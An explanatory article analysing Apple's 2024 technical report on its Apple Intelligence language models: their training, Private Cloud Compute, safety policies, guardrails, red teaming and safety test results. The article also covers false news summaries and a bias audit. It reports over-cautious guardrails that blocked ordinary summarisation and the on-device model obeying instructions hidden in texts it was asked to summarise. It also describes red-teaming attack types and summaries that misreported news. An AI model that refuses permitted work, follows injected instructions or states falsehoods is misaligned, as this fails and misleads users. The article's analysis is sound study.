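# Apple's July 2024 Technical Report on the Apple Intelligence Language Models and Its Safety Claims

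## What is the report, and which models does it describe?

*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, by Gunter, Wang and colleagues (2024), is a 47-page technical report in which Apple describes two language models, one small enough to run on a phone and a larger one that runs in data centres. Apple published it on 29 July 2024 and listed more than 150 authors. Apple Intelligence, a set of features for the iPhone, iPad and Mac, uses both models to rewrite text, summarise emails and notifications, make pictures and carry out actions inside apps. The report covers only the text models, though Apple also built a coding model and an image model. Most of the report is about engineering, but in a section headed "Responsible AI", Apple explains how it tried to keep the models from producing harmful text and gives the results of tests in which human graders looked for such text.

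Apple announced Apple Intelligence at its annual developers' conference on 10 June 2024 and published a short web post about the two models the same day. The full report came out seven weeks later, on the day developers received the first test versions of the features. Apple released the features to the public on 28 October. On 29 July, Apple (2024) replaced the figures in the June post with those from "the model versions and evaluations used in the technical report", so readers can easily mistake the July results now in the post for the original June ones. Apple (2025) did the same a year later with its post on the next models.

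Apple also posted the report on the preprint server arXiv, which lists a second version dated 27 May 2026. The author list now also includes Daniel Parilla, who submitted the new version. The two files have the same listed size, 19,292 kilobytes, so the text probably did not change.

Apple has since replaced the 2024 models twice. A second report with almost the same title, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), came out on 17 July 2025 and covers models that also handle images and more languages. On 8 June 2026 Apple announced a third generation of five models, which it built with Google.

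### The two models

Apple calls the smaller model AFM-on-device and the larger one AFM-server; AFM stands for Apple Foundation Model. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that a developer trains once and then adapts to many uses.

AFM-on-device has about 3 billion parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* lists 2.58 billion parameters that do the processing and 0.15 billion in the embedding table, which turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of 3,072 numbers. The model's vocabulary has 49,000 tokens, so the table holds 49,000 times 3,072 parameters, or about 150 million.

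Apple made AFM-on-device by training a model with 6.4 billion parameters and then pruning it, which meant removing the units inside its layers that a training run of 188 billion tokens had shown to matter least. It then trained the smaller model on 6.3 trillion tokens of text using distillation, a technique in which a small model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". At each step, the training target was a blend of the actual next token and the teacher's top prediction, with 90 per cent of the weight on the prediction. Distillation raised the model's score by about 5 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, and by about 3 per cent on a set of school mathematics problems. Starting from the pruned model added at most 2 per cent. In later training Apple also gave AFM-on-device more than a million answers written by other Apple models, so much of its behaviour, good and bad,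 comes from other models.

AFM-server has a larger vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and Apple trained it from scratch, also on 6.3 trillion tokens. Apple does not give the model's size, so outsiders cannot tell whether its scores are good for a model of that size.

### Private Cloud Compute

AFM-server runs on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system for AI requests. The system addresses a privacy problem common to cloud AI. A model needs the unencrypted request to answer it, so the service can't use end-to-end encryption, which hides a message from the company that carries it. A provider can promise to delete the data, but outsiders usually can't check that it does.

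Apple set itself five requirements in its design document, *Private Cloud Compute*. The servers may use a request only to answer it and must keep nothing afterwards, not even for debugging. Technical barriers must enforce this, rather than staff rules. Apple's engineers must have no remote login that would let them bypass these barriers. An attacker who breaks into one server must not be able to direct a chosen person's requests to it. Outside researchers must be able to verify all of this on the software that is actually running.

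The phone encrypts a request for a small group of servers whose certificates it has checked, and attaches a credential that proves the phone is allowed to use the service without revealing whose phone it is. The request then passes through another company's relay, which sees the phone's internet address and hides it from the server, but cannot read the request. The server decrypts the request, answers it and deletes it. Apple publishes the server software for inspection, and a phone will send data only to a server that can prove it runs a published version.

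Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, tested Apple's privacy claims by reverse engineering the software that runs on its phones and Macs. They summarize Apple's position as three claims: Apple never stores user data, uses it only for the request, and lets outsiders verify both. The third claim is only partly true. Apple has released documentation, compiled programs and some of the source code, but researchers cannot rebuild the programs from the code to confirm that the two match. The team did find that Apple's devices follow the published protocol and that answers do not depend on a user's earlier requests.

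They also found faults in the credentials. A "one-time" credential worked between two and five times, and the servers skipped a signature check in Apple's published code. A value stored with each credential could in principle be used to link one user's requests to one another, although Apple sends the pieces needed for this only to the server that handles the request. These faults depart from the documentation, but they are not evidence that Apple keeps anyone's data.

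The same team worked out which requests leave the device. On macOS 15.4, proofreading, rewriting and changes of tone stayed on the Mac, as did the automatic previews of emails in the Mail app. Summaries in Apple's Writing Tools, custom instructions and suggested replies to email went to the cloud. The operating system routes requests without notifying the user and has no setting that keeps everything local. In 2026 Apple began running some requests on Google Cloud as well, under the same privacy commitments, as it announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*.

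These protections keep requests private, but they don't prevent harmful answers and may make them harder for Apple to find. Dittmar and colleagues point out that the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude store conversations and use them to improve their models. Apple has given up that source of evidence, so it has to rely on its own tests and what users choose to report.

### From bulk text to a feature on a phone

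Both models went through the same main stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. After the first 6.3 trillion tokens, Apple trained the models on another trillion with a larger share of mathematics and code, then on 100 billion more in long sequences to help them handle long documents. After pre-training, a model can continue a text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions.

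Post-training teaches the models to follow instructions. Apple first trained them to imitate example conversations, some written by people and some generated by other models. It then asked people to compare two answers to the same prompt, say which was better and by how much, and grade each answer separately on criteria that included harmlessness. Apple used these judgements to train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer, and then adjusted the language models towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The post-training data also included safety examples.

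Apple then compressed AFM-on-device. At 16 bits per weight, the uncompressed model would need about 5.5 gigabytes of memory to run, a lot for a phone with other apps open. Apple reduced this to an average of 3.7 bits per weight, or roughly 1.3 gigabytes, mostly by having large groups of weights share a table of 16 values. The phone then stores only a 4-bit position in the table for each weight, while some layers use 2 bits per weight. Apple found that it could go as low as 3.5 bits on average without significant loss of quality, but it used 3.7 because that already fit in the available memory.

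Compression reduces the model's quality somewhat, and Apple recovers it with an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the base model without changing the original weights. A square grid of weights as wide as AFM-on-device, 3,072 by 3,072, holds about 9.4 million numbers. The adapter corrects that grid by adding the product of two thin grids, one 3,072 by 16 and the other 16 by 3,072. Together these hold about 98,000 numbers, around one per cent as many. A whole adapter of this kind takes up tens of megabytes.

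Apple then makes an adapter for each feature by training a copy of the repair adapter further on examples of one job, such as summarising email. When a user switches features, the phone swaps the adapter and keeps the base model in place. Apple wrote in 2024 that one base model could serve dozens of tasks this way.

### Three places to set behaviour

This design gives Apple three places in which to decide what a feature will and will not do.

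Every feature inherits what Apple trains into the base model, so no feature team has to repeat the full post-training. Apple gives this as its reason for putting a baseline of safety there. But features can have opposite needs. A summary of a news alert about a murder has to mention the murder, while a feature that composes birthday greetings has no reason to mention violence. A base model that avoided violence altogether would be useless for the news alert. Apple therefore avoided filtering its training text too heavily, so that the models would recognise the kinds of content some features have to handle.

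An adapter changes one feature without affecting the others, and Apple's summariser is the clearest example in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*. When AFM-on-device summarised a text, it tended to follow instructions or answer questions in that text, a weakness that attackers exploit in prompt injection. AFM-server did not have this weakness, so Apple collected many such texts, had AFM-server write proper summaries of them, and added the results to the training data for the summarisation adapter. The fix applies only to that adapter, so another feature on the same base model would need its own.

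A guardrail model is a separate model that checks a feature's inputs and outputs during use. It can stop a harmful answer, but it doesn't improve the language model's next answer.

The phone features thus run on a compressed base model with an adapter, and guardrails cover both input and output. Apple tested general ability on the uncompressed base models without adapters. Results for the base models are informative about every feature, but they are not enough to determine how any one feature behaves.

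Apple kept this arrangement after the 2024 models. In *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, Simon (2026) examined Apple's current system on a Mac through its logs, file reads and memory use. He found a base model with a small adapter for the use case and, in a separate process, two safety models of 300 million parameters each. After a long request, the safety process held 0.7 of the system's 2.0 gibibytes of memory. Simon notes that the separation lets Apple update the safety models without changing the main one.

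### The four principles

Apple says four "Responsible AI" principles guide all of this work. The first is to build tools for specific needs and respect how people choose to use them. The second is to represent users around the world authentically and avoid perpetuating stereotypes and bias. The third is to design with care, which means looking for possible misuse and harm at every stage and improving the tools with user feedback. The fourth is to protect privacy by processing data on the device and through Private Cloud Compute, and by not training its foundation models on users' private data or interactions.

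These are statements of intent. None includes a threshold, such as a rate of harmful answers above which Apple would hold a feature back, so an outsider cannot directly check whether the company has kept to them. Apple repeated them almost word for word for the 2026 models, adding a promise to "monitor" its tools as well as improve them.

Respecting users' choices can conflict with preventing harm. If someone asks a writing tool to polish an insulting message, refusing overrides a choice that Apple has promised to respect, but complying helps to write the insult. Apple acknowledges this conflict in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*. It keeps a list of kinds of harmful and sensitive content but does not block everything on it, because doing so could break that promise. Instead, it sets limits for each feature. A feature that works as a tool on what the user provides may be more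 permissive than one that may generate content beyond what the user asked for. The same sentence can therefore be acceptable from one feature and a violation from another.

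## How does Apple say it made the models safe?

Apple starts with a list of harmful and sensitive content and uses it to write rules for each feature. It applies those rules when it selects training text, trains the base models and their adapters, and runs the features. It also asks people to attack the models and says their findings can affect whether a feature is ready to ship. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* describes each of these steps but gives few numbers.

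### The taxonomy and the policies

Apple calls the list its safety taxonomy. In July 2024 it had 12 main categories and 51 subcategories, of which Apple names five:

- Hate Speech, Stereotypes, and Slurs
- Discrimination, Marginalization, and Exclusion
- Illegal Activities
- Adult Sexual Material
- Graphic Violence

Apple does not publish the rest of the list or any definitions, so an outsider can't tell whether the list covers bad medical advice or false claims about an election, or where they would fall. Apple revises the taxonomy regularly. By July 2025, according to the second *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, it had 6 categories and 58 subcategories, including "Controversial and Sensitive Topics" and "Algorithmic Biases and Stereotypes". Apple does not explain what it merged, added or dropped.

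The taxonomy only sorts content into kinds. Apple decides how to handle each kind in the safety policy it writes for each feature. It consults academics, AI ethicists, lawyers and trust-and-safety specialists on how severe a risk is and whether it would hurt some groups more than others.

Suppose a user asks a writing tool to fix the grammar in their short story, in which one character stabs another. The scene may count as graphic violence, but the user wrote it and wants to keep it, so a tool that refused or toned it down would fail at its job. If the user instead asked for a bedtime story about two brothers on a camping trip, a model that added the same scene, word for word, would be introducing violence the user didn't ask for. Under Apple's approach, the writing tool may keep the scene, while a feature that invents stories needs tighter limits.

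A policy can also call for a warning. dig.watch's *AI writing tools in Apple’s iOS 18.1 come with content restrictions* reports that, in a test version of the iPhone software, Writing Tools warned users that it was not designed for text containing swearing, drugs or violence, but still offered a rewrite. According to Apple's 2025 report, a slur may trigger a warning in Writing Tools but stop the phone from making a Genmoji, a custom emoji generated from a description.

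Apple aims to treat two kinds of content the same way everywhere, handling anything related to self-harm with special care and blocking illegal content. It doesn't explain what special care involves, which could be a helpline number, neutral wording or a refusal. It also doesn't define illegal content, and laws differ between countries. A news report about a burglary isn't illegal, and if Apple blocked every text that mentions a crime, its summariser could not handle ordinary news.

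### Filtering the training text

Apple's web crawler, Applebot, collects public web pages. Apple extracts the main text of each page, then removes unsafe material using hand-written rules and classifiers, which are models trained to sort text. The filters target sexual content, profanity, spam, and personal or financial details. Apple also conducts a legal review of every source.

Apple avoided heavy filtering to keep the models able to recognise difficult content, and also so that it could later change one feature's policy without having damaged the base model that all features share. It also cites Meta's Llama 2 paper, which suggests that avoiding very aggressive filtering may help with later safety training. Apple reports no test of this on its own models, and it doesn't say how much text the filters removed or how much harmful text they missed.

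In a separate step called decontamination, Apple removed documents that shared runs of 4 to 13 words with any of 811 standard benchmarks, unless the phrase was very common, so that the models could not score well by memorising test questions. This step has nothing to do with harmful content, but a 9to5Mac summary confuses it with the filtering described above. The summary says Apple tested the models with trigger phrases and then ran a "decontamination process" to exclude unacceptable responses.

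### Safety in post-training

Apple treats safety as one of many tasks in post-training and measures it alongside the others during development, whereas some developers train a model to be helpful and then add safety in a separate stage. A team that tests safety and helpfulness together is more likely to notice when improving one damages the other, such as when a model avoids harm by refusing so many requests that it stops being useful.

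More than 10 per cent of the training data at this stage is adversarial or concerns safety or sensitive topics. Apple prepared the adversarial part with outside vendors, following its own policies. The safety data includes:

- labels that assign single messages or whole conversations to safety categories
- judgements of which of two answers is better, and ratings of answers overall
- answers that human annotators rewrote.

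Apple used some of this material directly and some as a starting point for generating more. It does not give the total amount of post-training data, so readers can't convert the 10 per cent into a number of examples. It also doesn't say how much of that share covers clearly harmful requests and how much covers merely sensitive ones. The split matters because examples of clearly harmful requests mostly teach a model to refuse, while sensitive questions often deserve a careful answer.

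Apple set the proportions in the example conversations by raising and lowering each component's share, retraining the model and checking how its benchmark scores changed. Apple doesn't say whether those benchmarks included safety tests.

### The harmlessness grade

The reward model learns from human judgements on fixed scales. Graders compare two answers and mark one as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. They also grade each answer on instruction following, length, truthfulness and harmlessness. For harmlessness, they choose between major issue, minor issue and no issue.

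The reward model gives each answer a single number, r, as its reward. Apple converts the difference between two rewards into a probability that a person would prefer the chosen answer to the rejected one:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected))

Training pushes P towards a target that depends on the strength of the preference. Apple set the target at 0.95 for "significantly better", 0.85 for "better", 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.65 for "negligibly better". P equals its target when the chosen answer's reward is higher than the rejected answer's by about 2.9 for a significant preference and about 0.6 for a negligible one.

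The harmlessness grade enters through a second part of the training objective. The reward model has four extra outputs, one for each of the separate grades, and Apple penalises it for predicting those grades wrongly:

total loss = ranking loss + λ × grading loss

The loss is the quantity that training is meant to reduce, and λ sets how much the grades count. Apple calls the grading loss a regularisation term, meaning an extra requirement that helps a model learn more useful internal patterns. All the outputs use the same internal summary of the prompt and answer, so if that summary has to contain enough information to predict harm, the reward can use that information too. Apple found that adding the grades made the reward model more accurate, but it doesn't publish the value of λ or a separate result for harmlessness.

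When Apple trains the language model, it uses the reward r and does not subtract points for a predicted "major issue", so the harmlessness grade is not a direct penalty. If a grader slightly prefers a useful answer with a minor harmlessness issue to a safe but unhelpful one, the ranking loss pushes the useful answer's reward about 1.1 above the other's, whatever the harmlessness grades. The tradeoff between safety and helpfulness therefore depends mainly on the graders' overall preferences, which depend on instructions that Apple has not released.

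Errors in the reward model can also affect AFM-on-device, because Apple used the reward model to choose which of the other models' answers to each prompt AFM-on-device would learn from. If the reward model missed some kind of harm, AFM-on-device could learn from answers that contain it.

Apple kept the separate grades in its 2025 reward model and reported that graders' preferences differed on about 20 to 30 per cent of comparisons, usually when the prompt was subjective, difficult or obscure. The figure covers preference data in general, but many questions about sensitive topics are subjective, so graders may well disagree on those too.

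### Adapters and the summariser

Apple adds more safety examples when it trains the adapter for a feature. For the summariser, it wanted the adapter to resist malicious questions hidden in a text and to avoid making harmful or sensitive content more prominent in the summary than in the original.

The first goal addressed a fault in AFM-on-device, which could obey a text instead of summarising it. If an email asks "Can you send the budget by Friday?", the model might answer the question instead of reporting that the sender wants the budget by Friday. The same fault lets an attacker write an email that changes what the phone shows its owner.

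Apple trained the adapter on emails, messages and notifications from public datasets, vendors and its own staff. AFM-server wrote summaries of them. Apple used simple rules to remove summaries with the wrong length, format or point of view, and used other models for harder checks, such as whether the original text supported the summary. It kept roughly one in ten summaries.

To stop the adapter from following instructions in the text it was meant to summarize, Apple used simple rules to find texts containing questions or commands, then added them to the training data with summaries written by AFM-server. The summaries describe these requests, so the adapter learns to treat them as part of the content.

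Apple gives no failure rates from before or after this training, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The rules may also have missed attacks that don't look like ordinary questions or commands. Apple reports in its web post that in over 99 per cent of targeted adversarial examples, the summariser did not amplify sensitive content, but that result concerns the second goal. A year later, Apple still listed prompt injection among the risks it was working to reduce.

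### Guardrail models

Training makes a harmful answer less likely but can't rule it out, so Apple also uses guardrail models to check inputs and outputs. It cites Llama Guard, a Meta model that classifies prompts and answers, as earlier work of this kind. In its web post, Apple says these checks give each feature the information it needs to act responsibly. This suggests that one feature could block flagged content while another shows a warning.

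Apple did not describe the guardrail models' size, training data or thresholds in 2024. It also did not report how often the guardrails miss harmful content or how often they stop harmless content, which are the two error rates that matter most.

The second kind of error became visible after Apple opened its on-device model, with built-in guardrails, to app developers in 2025. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, one developer called the restrictions censorship and complained that the error messages did not explain what had triggered them. An Apple employee apologised and said the company was working to reduce false positives. For summarising material such as news articles, the employee recommended a setting that turns the guardrails off, but warned that the model itself may still refuse. These models were newer than those of 2024, but Apple had described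 the same difficulty then, that a tool has to process unpleasant text its user did not write and may need to read.

Apple has since adapted the guardrails to more languages. In 2025 it described an overrides list of terms that get special handling, which lets Apple respond to a newly discovered risk before the next version of the model is ready. In 2026 Apple mentioned language-specific guardrail models but again gave no error rates.

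### Red teaming

In red teaming, Apple deliberately tries to make its models give answers that break its policies, or harmful answers that no policy covers yet. The results influence the policies, the safety tests and decisions about whether a feature is ready to ship.

In the basic human task, Apple assigns a red teamer a category from the taxonomy and one or more types of attack. These include attempts to bypass the model's rules, persuasion, and unusual language such as slang, typos or a mixture of languages. The red teamer writes a message meant to draw out content in that category. If that fails, they can continue the conversation for a fixed number of turns. They then rate how harmful the model's output was, list any taxonomy categories it falls under and record how confident they are in their ratings.

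Assigning categories keeps everyone from attacking the same obvious weakness, but it also limits the search to harms already on Apple's list. Apple partly makes up for this by running separate projects for individual features to test known risks and look for unknown ones. In the basic task, the person who makes the attack also grades its result, and Apple does not mention a second grader. The confidence score can flag a doubtful rating, but it doesn't help when the grader is confident and wrong.

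Apple uses both its own staff and outside workers for red teaming. Because the work exposes people to disturbing material, participation is voluntary, and Apple strictly limits weekly hours and offers health and well-being resources around the clock. Internal red teamers can also raise concerns in weekly office hours and a Slack channel. Apple describes no equivalent for the external workers.

Automated red teaming uses software, sometimes including the language models themselves, to find weaknesses. Apple cites the Llama 2 paper for the suggestion that automated methods may produce more varied prompts than people do. Successful attacks can become training examples or test questions. Apple says it uses such methods but doesn't identify the attacking models or explain how it checks their results.

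Apple doesn't report the number of attacks in its human or automated red teaming, the share that succeeded or the faults they exposed. It also doesn't give the number of red teamers or the number of turns allowed. The description is detailed enough for another company to copy the basic task, but readers can't tell how hard Apple tried to break its models or how often it succeeded.

### Running generated code

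Apple tests its models' coding ability by running the programs they write. A faulty or malicious program could damage the computer that runs it or send data elsewhere. Apple therefore treats all generated code as unsafe and runs it in a sandbox, an environment with no access to the internet or to any internal or external service. The sandbox uses Firecracker, software that isolates programs in small virtual machines.

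Apple also used the sandbox to create coding examples for training. A model wrote questions, tests and several possible solutions, and Apple ran every solution against the tests and kept the one that passed the most. This produced 12,000 examples. The sandbox protects Apple's own systems during this work, but it doesn't check code for security flaws before a user receives it, and passing a test doesn't show that a program is secure.

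## What did the safety tests find, and how far do the results reach?

In Apple's main safety test, its two models broke the company's safety policy far less often than any rival. The gap is too large to be due to chance. But Apple wrote the policy and chose the prompts, and it probably tested the models in a different form from the one it shipped.

### The harmfulness test

For *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, Apple assembled more than a thousand adversarial prompts, which are designed to draw out bad answers. The prompts covered harmful content, sensitive topics and factuality. Human graders judged each model's answers against Apple's safety policy, and the violation rate is the share of answers that broke it.

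| Smaller models | Violation rate | Larger models | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM-on-device (Apple) | 7.5% | AFM-server (Apple) | 6.3% |
| Gemma-7B (Google) | 13.6% | GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 22.6% |
| Gemma-2B (Google) | 13.9% | Llama-3-70B (Meta) | 27.9% |
| Llama-3-8B (Meta) | 21.8% | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 28.8% |
| Phi-3-mini (Microsoft) | 24.4% | DBRX-Instruct (Databricks) | 43.7% |
| Mistral-7B (Mistral) | 51.3% | Mixtral-8x22B (Mistral) | 47.5% |

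The rivals were versions from the first half of 2024 or earlier, so the table is no guide to current models.

A different thousand prompts of the same kind would have given slightly different rates. The usual 95 per cent margin for a rate p measured on n prompts is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For AFM-server, with p = 0.063 and n = 1,000, the margin of error is 1.5 percentage points. For GPT-4 it is 2.8 points. The gap between the two models is 22.5 points, with a margin of about 3.2, so chance can't explain it. Chance also can't explain AFM-on-device's lead of 6.1 points over Gemma-7B, which has a margin of 2.7. But Apple's two models are only 1.2 points apart, with a margin of 2.2, so the test doesn't show that the larger one is safer.

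This calculation assumes that the prompts are a random sample and that every grade is right. Apple selected the prompts, and it doesn't report how often graders disagreed about violations.

### What counts as a violation

The graders applied Apple's policy to every model. Apple had also used that policy to choose adversarial training examples for its own models, while the other companies had trained theirs to follow different rules. If Apple's policy required a neutral answer to a political question, for example, and another company let its model argue one side on request, the graders would record a violation when that model did what its developer intended.

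Apple has good reason to test this way, since it needs to know whether a model follows the rules for its products. The results are weaker evidence that its models are safer in general. Apple hasn't published the policy, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap comes from differences between the companies' rules.

The violation rate also mixes harmful content with factual errors. Apple gives no breakdown by subject or severity, so the violations behind AFM-server's 6.3 per cent rate could be mostly wrong dates or mostly instructions for crimes. Factual errors probably don't explain the whole ranking, because GPT-4 was more knowledgeable than GPT-3.5 but had a higher violation rate, and the gap was larger than chance would produce. GPT-4 may have answered some requests that GPT-3.5 refused, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

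### How Apple chose the prompts

Apple removed "easy" prompts, which different versions of its model had consistently answered without much harm. This saved graders' time, but the violation rate is therefore not the rate that users would meet, even those who attack the model. If Apple had started with 2,000 prompts and kept the harder 1,000, and AFM-server had failed on 63 prompts, all among those kept, its violation rate would have been 6.3 per cent on the kept prompts but about 3 per cent on the full set.

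The filtering could have favored either Apple or its rivals. Removing prompts that Apple's models always handled well also removed any GPT-4 failures on those prompts, which would have made Apple's lead look smaller. But the remaining prompts were ones that some version of Apple's model had answered badly, so Apple's developers could train against those failures, while the rivals' developers could not. Apple doesn't say how many prompts it removed or which versions of the model it used to choose them.

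Apple also ran the same kind of safety evaluation throughout development, and its red-teaming results could be used in both the training data and the tests. When developers repeatedly adjust a model against one kind of test, its score on that test tends to improve more than its resistance to new attacks. Apple removed its evaluation prompts from the training data, but it describes this step alongside its test of general ability, so it is unclear whether the safety prompts were included. Even if they were, this would remove only copies and leave similar prompts in the training data.

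Apple concedes part of this in its web post, writing that "we understand the limitation of our safety benchmark" and that red teaming continues. Prompts that outsiders wrote and none of the developers had seen would be a better basis for comparing companies.

### Refusals and the preference tests

A model can also get a low violation rate by refusing too much, and Apple doesn't report how often its models refuse harmless requests, such as how to "kill" a frozen computer program. Apple ran a second test on the safety prompts that partly makes up for this omission. Several graders compared each pair of answers from two models side by side, without seeing the models' names, and chose the better answer or called a tie.

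Apple's models won more often than they lost against each of the ten rivals, and Apple concludes that graders found its models' answers safer and more helpful. Graders preferred AFM-server's answer to GPT-4's on 62.2 per cent of the prompts, but GPT-4 broke the policy on only 28.8 per cent. So on at least a third of the prompts, graders preferred Apple's answer even though GPT-4's was acceptable under the policy. They may have liked its tone, caution or usefulness, but Apple doesn't report their reasons.

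This test still can't rule out needless refusals, because refusing an adversarial prompt is often the right answer. Over-caution shows up on harmless requests, and Apple's separate preference test on 1,393 general prompts is better evidence for those. Safety was one of that test's 13 categories, and the others included coding, mathematics, writing and summarisation.

| Comparison | Prompts | Apple preferred | Tie | Rival preferred |
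|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFM-server and GPT-4 | Safety | 62.2% | 28.7% | 9.1% |
| AFM-server and GPT-4 | General | 29.3% | 31.9% | 38.8% |
| AFM-on-device and Gemma-7B | Safety | 42.9% | 41.5% | 15.6% |
| AFM-on-device and Gemma-7B | General | 43.7% | 26.8% | 29.5% |

AFM-server also lost to Llama-3-70B on the general prompts, by 35.3 to 31.7 per cent, and AFM-on-device lost to Llama-3-8B by 38.3 to 29.7. Yet the text of *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* states that graders preferred Apple's models over competitors, without mentioning these losses. Cult of Mac's enthusiastic article, *Apple shows why it’s ahead in AI, not behind*, correctly reports from the charts that Apple is slightly behind Llama 3 and GPT-4.

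Apple's web post goes further than the report by listing both Llama models among those that Apple's models outperform or compare well with. The July charts now in the post contradict this claim, which may be left over from the June results.

AFM-server is unlikely to be severely over-cautious. In the general test, it beat GPT-3.5 by 51.5 to 21.1 per cent, which would be hard for a model that often refused ordinary requests. Milder over-caution could still have made it lose some of the comparisons with GPT-4.

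### Tested models and shipped models

Apple doesn't specify the setup for the safety test, but a footnote in the web post lists 16-bit precision for both Apple's models and the open-source ones. Apple therefore probably tested the uncompressed base models, as it did for general ability, rather than the system that runs on the phone.

Apple measured how much ability the model lost through compression. With the repair adapter, the compressed model kept 96.0 per cent of the original's score on school mathematics and 94.8 per cent on AlpacaEval, a test in which another AI model compares answers. Its score for following precise instructions didn't fall. None of these benchmarks measures safety, so compression's effect on the violation rate is unknown. Guardrails should have stopped some of the harmful answers that graders counted, so the released features may have been safer than the base models.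 Adapters could have raised or lowered the violation rate.

Some outside evidence exists for the server model, but only about its ability. Dittmar and colleagues ran benchmarks on the model that Apple serves through Private Cloud Compute. It scored noticeably below Apple's published results when each prompt included five worked examples, and between Apple's 2024 and 2025 figures when they gave it no examples and had it reason step by step. They suspect that differences in setup explain much of the gap, so their results don't show that Apple served a weaker model than it tested.

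### The summarisation tests

Apple's tests of its summariser come closer to the released product, because they included the feature's adapter. The graders were full-time Apple employees with a degree in a writing-related subject, and they had to pass training and keep up a consistent standard. They read the original text and the summary, then marked the summary good, neutral or poor on five points:

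- composition, which covers grammar, readability and brevity
- comprehensiveness
- groundedness, or whether the original text supports everything in the summary
- following the feature's instructions on style and format
- harmfulness, judged by Apple's safety taxonomy.

A summary counted as good only if it was good on all five, and as poor if it was poor on any one.

| Type of text | Good | Poor |
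|---|---|---|
| Emails | 71.3% | 7.2% |
| Messages | 63.0% | 15.9% |
| Notifications | 74.9% | 10.0% |

Apple compared these results with those of Gemma-7B, Phi-3-mini and Llama-3-8B. Its summariser had the highest share of good summaries for all three types of text. On emails, however, Gemma-7B was almost level, with 70.9 per cent good, and had a smaller share of poor summaries, at 4.5 per cent. Apple had trained its adapter to meet its own design specifications. It doesn't mention doing the same for the other models, and without that training they would be at a disadvantage on style and format.

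According to its web post, Apple tested 750 responses for each type of text, so about 75 notification summaries were rated poor. Apple doesn't say how many of those were false or harmful and how many were only clumsy. The five-part grade doesn't separate them, since a summary with bad punctuation and one that falsely reports a death can both be rated "poor".

Apple also reports that the summariser did not amplify sensitive content in over 99 per cent of adversarial examples. This result is hard to interpret because Apple doesn't give the number of examples or define "amplify". Apple acknowledges in the same passage of the web post that summaries sometimes lose important nuance or detail.

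### False news alerts

Apple released the summariser in October 2024, and false summaries of news alerts soon appeared. On 21 November a summary of *New York Times* alerts included the words "Netanyahu arrested", but the newspaper had reported only that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. A journalist at the investigative news organisation ProPublica posted a screenshot of the summary, which the BBC could not independently verify.

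In December the BBC complained to Apple about a summary of BBC alerts that falsely said "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione is the man accused of murdering the American health insurance executive Brian Thompson. The other two items, about Syria and South Korea, were accurate. The BBC said that its audiences must be able to trust anything published in its name, including notifications. Apple declined to comment at the time.

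More errors followed in January 2025. The BBC's *Apple urged to withdraw 'out of control' AI news alerts* reports that one summary named Luke Littler the winner of the world darts championship hours before it began, and another falsely said that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. The article also shows an accurate BBC alert about Mangione's "angry outburst" outside court beside the false claim that he had shot himself.

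Apple then said publicly that the features were in beta, that the summaries were optional and that an update would make clearer when text came from Apple Intelligence. It asked users to report unexpected summaries. The BBC replied that the summaries "in some cases completely contradict" its reporting. Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, objected that a label would leave users to work out whether the news was true.

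Later that month Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps and put those for other apps in italics. A spokesperson said Apple was working on improvements and would release them in a future update, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. Reporters Without Borders wanted the feature kept off until there was "zero risk" of a false headline. Jonathan Bright of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, said companies had no systematic way to guarantee this apart from human oversight.

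The harmfulness test was unlikely to catch these errors because its prompts were attacks meant to provoke bad answers, while these summaries came from ordinary news alerts. The test of sensitive content also used adversarial examples, but it was more relevant because the Mangione summary wrongly described an angry outburst as self-harm, a subject Apple says it always treats with special care.

Apple's general summarisation test could have caught all of these errors. Graders checked groundedness, and a careful grader would have marked "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" as poor. The test set also included stacks of documents, much like the grouped alerts that went wrong. Apple may well have seen such errors among the 10 per cent of notification summaries that were poor, and released the feature anyway. It hasn't said whether the test set included breaking news or what error rate it considered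 acceptable.

A test of this size can miss rare errors. If a serious falsehood occurs once in every 1,000 summaries, a sample of 750 has a 47 per cent chance of containing none, yet a feature on millions of phones would produce that error many times a day. Testing the text alone would also not reveal the harm caused by displaying Apple's mistakes under a news organisation's name and logo.

News summaries returned in a test version of iOS 26 in July 2025. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) reports that users could turn them on or off for each category of app, and that Apple labelled each one "Summarized by Apple Intelligence". Apple also showed users a red warning that summarisation "may change the meaning of original headlines", according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*. Apple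 said it had improved the summaries. The warning makes errors easier to recognise but does not show that they became less common.

### An outside audit of a later model

AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, tested a later on-device model's summaries for bias. Its *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) describes how the researchers wrote 200 news stories and varied the main character's ethnicity. The model summarised each version ten times, for 8,000 summaries in all, according to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*. The summaries mentioned the character's ethnicity 53 per cent of the time when the character was white, 64 per cent when Black, 86 per cent when Hispanic and 89 per cent when Asian.

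The team also wrote more than 70,000 short texts about two people with different jobs, each with a pronoun that could refer to either. A faithful summary would keep the ambiguity, but in 77 per cent of cases the model assigned the pronoun to one person. About two thirds of those choices followed gender stereotypes, such as making the nurse "she" and the surgeon "he".

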